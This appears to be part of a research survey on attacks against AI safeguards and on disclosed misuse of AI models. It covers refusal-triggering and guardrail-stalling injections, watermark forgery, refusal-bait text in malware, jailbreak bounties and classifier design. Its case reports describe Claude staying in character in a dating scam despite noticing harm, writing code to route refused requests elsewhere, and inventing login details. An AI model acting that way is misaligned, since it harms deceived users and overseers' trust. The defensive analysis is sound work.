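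The attack made Llama Guard 3, an open-weight classifier from Meta, block more than 97 per cent of harmless requests when the attacker knew its parameters. When the attacker did not, it blocked between 51 and 87 per cent, depending on where the attacker's text appeared. Under the same attack, GPT-4o refused fewer than 16 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models which reason before answering are harder to confuse, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o is not usually counted as a reasoning model.

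Someone who can already change files on a user's computer could do worse things than cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues reply that causing refusals is stealthier than, for example, shutting the program down. A user who gets repeated refusals may blame an overcautious model.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes a later attack that requires less access. It targets systems that look up documents before they answer, as many company chatbots do. The attacker plants a document that sets off the model's safeguards when somebody asks about a chosen subject. A hospital's assistant might then refuse questions about one drug but answer other questions normally, which would make the attack hard to notice.

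In NIST's taxonomy, these attacks are availability breakdowns. Vassilev and colleagues write that planted text can disable a whole system or just one of its functions. None of their three examples of how attackers do this involves deliberately triggering a safeguard.

A safeguard that compares messages from many users can spread the damage further. Developers are interested in such systems because an attacker searching for a jailbreak may send thousands of variations on one request from different accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues built one that sorts similar messages into groups (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, 2026). If a language model classifies a group as harmful, the system blocks every later message in that group, including innocent questions on the same topic.

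Sabolić and colleagues found that an attacker could get ordinary topics blocked in this way. When the attacker sent 250 hostile messages, or 0.1 per cent of all traffic, the share of harmless messages blocked rose by 5.2 percentage points. Even without an attack, the system blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless messages, ten times as many as a classifier that judged each message separately. The researchers tested only their own system, using public collections of chats, so it is unclear how many messages an attacker would need against a service with millions of users.

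Making a safeguard stricter gives attackers more false positives to exploit. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recommends extending one kind of safeguard to cover images as well as text, but warns that the wider coverage blocks more harmless requests, which attackers could exploit to cause denial of service.

### Stalling an agent

An attacker can also stop an agent by making its safeguard slow, without causing a wrong decision. Some agents have a guardrail, a second language model that must check each action before the agent carries it out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that text planted in a web page or file could make guardrails reason for much longer, producing 13 to 63 times as much text as usual across eight models. In one test, a single check took more than twelve minutes, and other agents that shared the guardrail had to wait about two minutes for their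 turn.

The obvious remedy is a time limit, but the designer must then decide what happens when it expires. A system that "fails open" lets the action go ahead, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. Zhou and colleagues tried both with a web agent on ten shopping tasks. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed three if the system failed closed and six if it failed open.

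With only ten tasks, the difference between five and six means little, although Zhou and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the guardrail mistakenly blocking some legitimate actions. More importantly, when the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and submitted a transaction that no safeguard had reviewed. A better guardrail model may not help, since more capable models sometimes reasoned for even longer.

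### Forged watermarks

A watermark in AI-generated text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers normally can't notice but a detector can find. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. If there are many more than chance would produce, the text probably came from that model.

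An attacker can imitate a watermark without the key. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a second model on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, a process called distillation, and the second model learned to produce the watermark. When the researchers gave it harmful requests, the answers judged harmful had a median p-value of 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce such a strong watermark pattern in about two texts out of a thousand.

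The median answer had 593 tokens. A quarter of all tokens are on the green list, so an ordinary text of that length would contain about 148 green ones. A p-value of 0.002 corresponds to roughly 180. A fairly small surplus of green tokens is therefore enough to falsely attribute a text to Llama 2-Chat.

*DITTO* (2025) uses the same principle to make false news appear to come from a trusted model. *RLSpoofer* (2026) tests five attacking models on six watermarking schemes and reports serious weaknesses, although the attacker had no access to the detector or to details of the watermark.

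A forger can also start with genuine watermarked text and change what it means. Designers want a watermark to survive light editing, so that a cheat can't remove it by replacing a few words, but such a watermark may also survive malicious editing. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a passage of praise becomes harsh criticism. If the watermark is still there, the developer gets the blame. The paper proposes a defence, but the problem is difficult because the watermark has to survive light editing but not a malicious change of meaning.

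Forgery could also help a developer whose model did produce something harmful, because the developer can claim that the watermark was faked. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) mentions this way of evading accountability. It also found that the best forgeries of the time left traces that distinguished them from genuine watermarks, but it was published before *DITTO* and *RLSpoofer*, so newer forgeries may be harder to recognise. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no watermarking technique is effective and robust in all circumstances. A watermark can support an accusation, but on its own it is weak evidence against anyone a forger had reason to frame.

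### Inverted harm scores

Some drug-design models use a predicted toxicity score to avoid dangerous molecules. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported reversing this part of the scoring so that their model favored toxic molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, the model proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic.

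Urbina and colleagues withheld the operational details and published the result as a warning. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the predictions may be wrong, and an attacker would still have to produce whatever the model proposed. The review therefore limits its conclusion to how easily someone can redirect such a model. More generally, if a measure is accurate enough to steer a search away from harm, someone can also use it to search for harmful results.

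### Records kept for safety

AI developers that verify users' identities or search old conversations for signs of misuse have to collect sensitive information, which thieves may want. The clearest example of this danger is IDScan, an American company that checks identity documents for businesses such as car rental firms and entertainment venues, though it isn't an AI developer.

In September 2026, IDScan announced that an intruder might have copied customer information from its cloud service. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a criminal marketplace was advertising access to more than 153 million scans. According to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026), the company was still investigating but estimated the number at 13 to 15 million or more. *Hackers Had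 A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (Techdirt, 2026) treats the breach as the predictable result of requiring people to identify themselves online.

Six members of Congress wrote to several verification companies in November to ask how they protect such data. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that the lawmakers were concerned about foreign adversaries as well as fraud, because commercial data linked to government credentials can reveal how people behave.

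Conversations with a chatbot may reveal more than a driving licence, since people ask about their illnesses, marriages and employers' plans. Safeguards that look for patterns across accounts put more of this information at risk. The system that Sabolić and colleagues tested has to cover every user's messages and keep some of the text, because a language model reads a sample from each large group.

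A developer can reduce the possible loss by deleting records sooner, or by storing only the result of an identity check and discarding the scan. But with early deletion, an attacker who works slowly over several months may go unnoticed because they leave too little evidence in any one period.

### Attacks seen in use

The denial-of-service and watermark results above come from experiments, but the best-documented real attempts to exploit refusals are in malware. Security teams increasingly use language models to inspect suspicious files, and some criminals and spies now put text in their malware that is meant to make those models refuse.

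*GuardBreaker*, an article on WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. ESET's researchers found that the group had added a request for help with a nuclear weapon to a comment in its code. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, but an AI scanner reads them. The group apparently hoped that the scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. The comment is good evidence of what the group intended, but it doesn't show that the trick worked on any scanner.

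A wave of malware called Hades, which infected software used in biological research, carried similar text about biological and nuclear weapons. SC Media quotes researchers at Socket, a security company that analysed the malware, as saying that ordinary detection methods still work. They think the trick mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model for the first inspection.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text written to obstruct AI analysis. In its tests, the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour about 35 per cent of the time. The samples also used tricks other than provoking refusals, so this figure isn't a success rate for refusals. The earliest sample simply told any AI reader that the program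 was harmless. Fetterman also notes that the text must be readable to have any effect, so defenders can search for it. For example, a comment about nuclear weapons in a seemingly ordinary script is a good reason to inspect the script more closely.

One reported prank or attack on an AI agent rests on weaker evidence. Anthropic had published a test phrase that made Claude refuse, so that programmers could check how their products handled refusals. On the website Hacking the Cloud, Frichette showed that an outsider could plant the phrase in material that a Claude-based tool would read. If the tool kept the phrase in the conversation, Claude refused every later request. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post giving a single first-hand account, reports that someone put the phrase on a Wikipedia talk page and that an agent's session ended each time it fetched the page. *Break LLM Workflows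 with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, a summary of Frichette's article, says that the behaviour has since been patched.

### What designers can do

A simple rule about refusals solves much of this problem for malware scanners. An analysis of Hades republished by Security Boulevard (2026) advises that if a scanner refuses to examine a file, it should escalate the file and never clear it. The decoy then draws attention to the malware. Fetterman recommends that scanners be built to treat the text in a file as evidence and never as instructions. This is sensible, but current language models can't guarantee that separation. The rule about refusals is more dependable because ordinary software can enforce it.

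Changing the safeguard itself is harder. When Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences against their attack, it succeeded less often, but the safeguards then caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones. They advise checking the system by hand when an unusual number of requests fail.

Designers can also limit the harm from a wrong refusal. An application can remove the text that caused it from the conversation, so that one planted phrase doesn't block everything afterwards. An agent whose guardrail has stalled can continue with steps that are easy to undo, such as reading a page, and leave payments for its user to approve. An attacker could still delay those payments.

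People also need to know that a safeguard has blocked them and how to object. In April 2026, a programmer asked Claude Code about some settings in a common programming tool and was refused. According to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), the notice gave the reason, linked to a form for requesting an exemption and suggested switching to another model. The form may help a professional who is blocked repeatedly, while the other model offers a way to finish the day's work. But such a notice also gives attackers the reason for a refusal, and some automated jailbreak searches can work just from whether each message was blocked.

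## What have malicious users done with AI, and how much did it help them?

Tests of safeguards show what an attacker could get from an AI system, but most evidence of what malicious users have actually done comes from the companies whose systems they used. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, continues a series the company began about two and a half years earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and unauthorised distillation.

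The people in Anthropic's cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, the company found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### A lone hacker with stolen keys

In spring 2026, a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, students' applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

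Claude helped the hacker develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. The hacker also used Claude to direct other AI agents that scouted targets and reviewed code. Finally, the hacker built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of others from earlier breaches, and published it on the dark web. Anyone who found it could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

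Neither refusal training nor any classifier prevented this. Account safeguards failed too, because the hacker did not need an account. Companies that build products on Claude identify themselves to Anthropic with API keys, which work like passwords, and some had left their keys exposed in public software. The hacker collected these keys and rotated among them, which mixed the hostile requests with the owners' legitimate ones. The campaign ran this way for a month, and the hacker had the data by the time Anthropic disrupted it.

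Anthropic believes that a campaign on this scale would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, since few people can find software flaws, write malware and build a search engine on their own within a few months. But nobody knows how skilled this hacker already was. The company also acknowledges that none of the cyber operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique. By its account, AI mainly helped attackers by doing work that would otherwise have required more people.

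The same is true of its other cyber cases. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware if so. Defenders normally expect each new detection to create days or weeks of work for an attacker, so automatic rebuilding could shift much of that work to the defenders.

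People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and decided how to make money from it. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the amount of work an attacker hands over to AI doesn't reliably indicate how much damage the attack does.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic first described largely automated hacking in November 2025, when it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. According to the company, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decisions. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm and splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless.

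Some security specialists doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that would have let other defenders look for the same attackers. The group had relied on ordinary hacking tools and had succeeded against few targets. It was also unclear what 80 or 90 per cent of "the work" meant. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented login details, so the attackers had to check its claims.

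Anthropic's 2026 account is easier to check because it lists domains and network addresses for several operations. Anthropic also says its identification of the Russian group matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group of Russian state hackers. Microsoft had separately described in July 2026 how this group infected hotel guests' devices. This supports Anthropic's account of the attack, though not its estimate of how much Claude contributed.

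Google and Microsoft have reported the same trend from different evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on misuse of Google's own Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. It describes attackers shifting from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. By the November edition, attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work autonomously. Google sees this among both criminals and state groups, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

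Google has also identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit.

*Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that attackers have gained the advantage over defenders. In its annual report, Microsoft (2026) presents AI as speeding up both sides. All of these companies sell AI, and Google and Microsoft also sell protection against hackers, so they have some interest in alarming their customers. Still, Mandiant's investigators start from a victim's computers, where they can find attacks by people who have never used Gemini. Their evidence is a useful check on reports from AI developers, but it can't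 show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

### A network of dating apps

In the largest fraud case Anthropic describes, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. It advertised that all the profiles belonged to real people, but about three quarters were personas run by Claude. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people.

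The studio also hired people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. These workers made the apps seem authentic, and a smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to send.

Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person who sent a message every 30 seconds through an eight-hour shift would send 960, so the studio would have needed about 175 people working every day to match that output. Fraudsters have long hired people for this kind of work, and the AI made it much cheaper.

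Refusal training failed because hardly anything in a single conversation looked wrong. The studio's standing instructions resembled those of a legitimate companion app, and the model could not see the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but Claude stayed in character anyway. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic's ban on customers in China also failed, because the studio bought access through resellers.

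Investigating the accounts as a group finally worked. Anthropic banned them and passed its findings to Apple, Google and other AI developers. It had counted messages and users, but these figures don't show how much money the users lost.

### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's October report covers two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. In the Russian campaign, operatives set up a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and that much of what the centre published was their own research. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also seemed intended to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

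The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to attract fact-checks and official denials. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI saw them writing reports to an unknown superior, not creating campaign material. These reports helped investigators find campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

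OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operatives got around this by using VPNs, which hide a user's location. The company banned the accounts after the campaign had achieved some success.

Anthropic describes nine influence operations, two of which are worth comparing with this one. Both companies rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

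| Campaign | Work done by AI | How it reached people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for a network that published at least 8,913 in about 20 languages | About 70 websites, matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters | Two |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts, employment contracts and assessments of staff | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |
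| Russian campaign in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, with some forgeries and scripts | A front organisation with real local employees, social media and news outlets | Five |

The agency produced the most material with AI but reached hardly anyone, while the campaign in Latin America produced the least with AI and got the highest rating. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since two companies rated them, but Anthropic reports a similar pattern across its own cases. Most of the material in those cases drew little or no genuine attention, and the operations that reached large audiences did so through state media. Language models make articles almost free to produce, but a radio station or a trusted local researcher is still expensive.

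The Iranian campaign fits this pattern too. According to Antoniuk, its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI was struck by how closely both campaigns resembled complex campaigns from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

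Reaching people also doesn't necessarily mean influencing them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is still an open question whether they change public opinion.

A refusal can prevent one harmful act, but the user can often keep the rest of the project going with requests that look like ordinary office work. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude objected to scoring employees on their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a February case in which ChatGPT refused to help someone linked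 to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

### Biological research

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. All five of its cases involve working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

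In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Such work can help develop vaccines, but this project was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where the company doesn't offer its service.

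The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. The platform's developer then set up the platform to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the later code for this because the developer had described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, leaving the researcher with two of its weakest, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. A third researcher used the much more capable Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. No classifier blocked this work, since its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

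Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The researchers had clearly broken Anthropic's rules on where customers may be located, but it is much less clear that they had misused biology, because such research is dual use.

### Compared with what?

A disclosed case shows what someone achieved with an AI system, but measuring how much the system helped also requires knowing what they would have achieved without it. Anthropic tries to estimate the difference from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but its investigators can't observe how the same operation would have gone without Claude.

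How much a model helped these users also depends on what they would have done without it. The dating studio gained an enormous amount compared with typing every message by hand, but perhaps very little compared with using an open-weight model, since flirting doesn't require the best AI. The lone hacker probably gained more from a strong model, because finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is hard. But some open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

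The right comparison depends on the question. To find out whether AI overall has made the world more dangerous, researchers should compare an attacker who uses AI with the same person using a search engine. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards should ask what the attacker would do if the developer's model refused. In the chikungunya case, the user turned to a competitor's model, so Anthropic's classifier reduced total harm only to the extent that the other model was less capable or also refused.

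Experiments can directly measure how much AI helps. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for producing a virus. Some used leading AI models, and others had only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the figure for the AI group would be about 54 per cent, with an interval of 41 to 66 per cent. If only 2 per cent of the internet group had done so, the figure for the AI group would be about 9 per cent. The effect is large either way, but in the second case most novices would still be unable to write a feasible protocol with AI.

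The institute scored protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential component was missing, and checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. However, someone who can write a feasible protocol may still fail to carry it out, for example by contaminating the samples.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested this next step by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, either with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group, a difference of one person. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real one. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined analysis estimated that its success rate on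 a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

The two results are compatible if AI helps novices more with planning than with practical work. Both are also old by the field's standards, since the institute's report covers models released up to October 2025 and participants in the Active Site trial used models from mid-2025. Anthropic says it can no longer give its earlier assurance that its models are well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

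### What the companies can and can't see

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found rather than typical misuse. Most criminal users achieve far less than the lone hacker did.

For cyberattacks, a broader sample comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 560 of them (67.3 per cent) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This figure measures what people tried to do, not how often the malware worked. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than the others.

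Each AI company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) observes that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models for different parts of the work. For example, OpenAI found evidence connecting the Russian campaign in Latin America to an organisation called Politology, and Anthropic linked the operator of the one in the Central African Republic to the same organisation. Neither company could have learned from its own records alone that Politology was using both ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

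The companies seldom learn how much harm resulted. Anthropic says it cannot see what an influence operation does after it goes live, so it relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. Some of the evidence comes from the attackers themselves. The criminals in one case claimed they could remotely control car chargers in people's homes, and the Russian operatives reported their successes to a superior they had reason to impress.

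Publishing these reports also benefits the companies. A frightening case makes the product look powerful and its maker vigilant, and Anthropic's accusations against Chinese competitors support its argument for restricting their access. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the company's claims could not be verified and that the media repeated them uncritically. The complaint is fair for the biological cases, since outsiders can't investigate scientists and institutions that Anthropic won't name, but less fair for those cyber and fraud cases in which the company published addresses, domains and app names. Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing facts, such as that Claude wrote code that helped people get around its own refusals.

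Selecting dramatic cases makes AI look more useful to attackers than it usually is, while undetected cases make misuse look rarer than it is. The reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but they are a very poor guide to how common those kinds are.

### Predictions of a major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock, Juelich and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out why. The paper covers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

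Writing down predictions about how an attack will happen is useful because almost any explanation seems obvious after a disaster. But these predictions can mostly be checked only after an attack, and the dispute with sceptics is largely about whether there will be one.

Sceptics can point out that attackers had plenty of information before chatbots existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its attempts to kill people with biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. If the main obstacles are practical skill, materials and avoiding the police, improving written instructions won't remove them. The Active Site trial gives this argument some support, as do the disclosed cases, in which criminals and spies mostly used AI to speed up familiar tasks. OpenAI (2025) had already concluded that the attackers it saw in 2025 were fitting AI into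 their existing methods.

The argument is weaker than it was, however, because models can now help with some of the practical obstacles too. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best systems were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at giving advice on failed laboratory experiments. The central disagreement about biology is whether such advice can replace years of practice, and only larger trials with current models are likely to settle it.

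Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, so sceptics can't rely on that obstacle here. Anthropic's cases suggest that one person can already attack dozens of organisations within a few months. The people who have done this wanted to make money, steal secrets or cause political embarrassment. Most of them had reason to keep their victims' systems running, but a terrorist with the same tools might not.

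## Which defences reduce misuse, and what do they cost?

The attackers that Anthropic and OpenAI caught often got past one safeguard before another stopped them. GovAI identifies five safeguards at three levels: changes to the model itself (such as data filtering and refusal training), control of its use (monitoring and access limits), and evaluation before release. Evaluation helps developers decide what other safeguards a model needs, but it doesn't directly stop anyone.

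The evidence for these measures is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says little is known about how well safeguards work in real use, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Data filtering is the easiest to test because researchers can train the same model with and without it. In two cases, however, they put the cost of undoing it at under $100.

### What classifiers add to refusal training

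Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of how much protection refusal training gives by itself. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers that check requests and answers. The model blocked 14 per cent of the prompts on its own and more than 95 per cent with the classifiers. Anthropic chose these attacks for their strength, so the 14 per cent is a poor guide to how often the model refused plainly worded requests.

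Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. To win, someone had to find a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. The version tested on the 10,000 prompts raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that could be due to chance. It needed 23.7 per cent more computing power.

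In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a system of this kind to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

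*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its 2025 system, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. An attacker could have the model disguise its answer to look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Anthropic replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which also reads the answer in the context of the conversation. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. The new rate is about half the old one, but with so few weaknesses found, the difference could easily be chance.

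The exchange classifier also cost about 50 per cent more to run than the two older ones. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reuses numbers the model has already computed. This version cut the computing cost to a fortieth of the exchange classifier's, or roughly 1 per cent of the cost of running the model, based on the 2025 figure of 23.7 per cent.

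Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. In 1,700 hours, testers found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight of their questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An unclaimed bounty, like the one for Fable 5, is therefore weaker evidence of security than one might assume from the hours spent testing.

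Classifiers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful, because the model has to work in disguised form to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks of this type. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks reduced accuracy only a little, however, so skilled attackers can avoid much of this loss.

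### Four categories and a safety margin

These classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has also published the four categories of request that it trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
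| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. Fable 5 blocks high-risk tasks for everyone because a classifier can't check whether a tester is authorised.

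The risk of letting a model find a software flaw depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. If they could, blocking the request would do little to stop a criminal and would hinder anyone trying to fix the software. Anthropic should therefore update which requests it blocks as other models improve, because a request it has good reason to block in June may be safe to allow by December.

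Anthropic creates its safety margin by setting a low threshold for blocking suspicious requests. The margin catches more harmful requests and gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who can fool the classifier only slightly will get answers to requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous, but not to the most harmful ones.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported that they had got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do the same, and the request fell within the safety margin. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. By then the US government had restricted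 the model because of the report, so Anthropic had more at stake than the technical risk.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When attackers are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks are harmless. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter blocks 90 per cent of malicious requests and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. That amounts to 9 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 557 blocked requests is malicious.

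A better filter that wrongly blocked only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests would still block about 500 of them to stop the same 9 malicious ones. Catching the tenth might require a larger safety margin. If that doubled the original filter's error rate, the developer would block another 5,000 harmless requests to stop one more attack. That may be worthwhile if the attack could lead to an epidemic, but hardly if someone is trying to write a fraudulent email.

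A developer also shouldn't ban people for a single blocked request. In the first example, doing so would ban hundreds of honest customers for each attacker. Sending the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, does much less harm to honest customers. A ban is easier to justify when an account has a long record of suspicious requests.

### When two layers fail together

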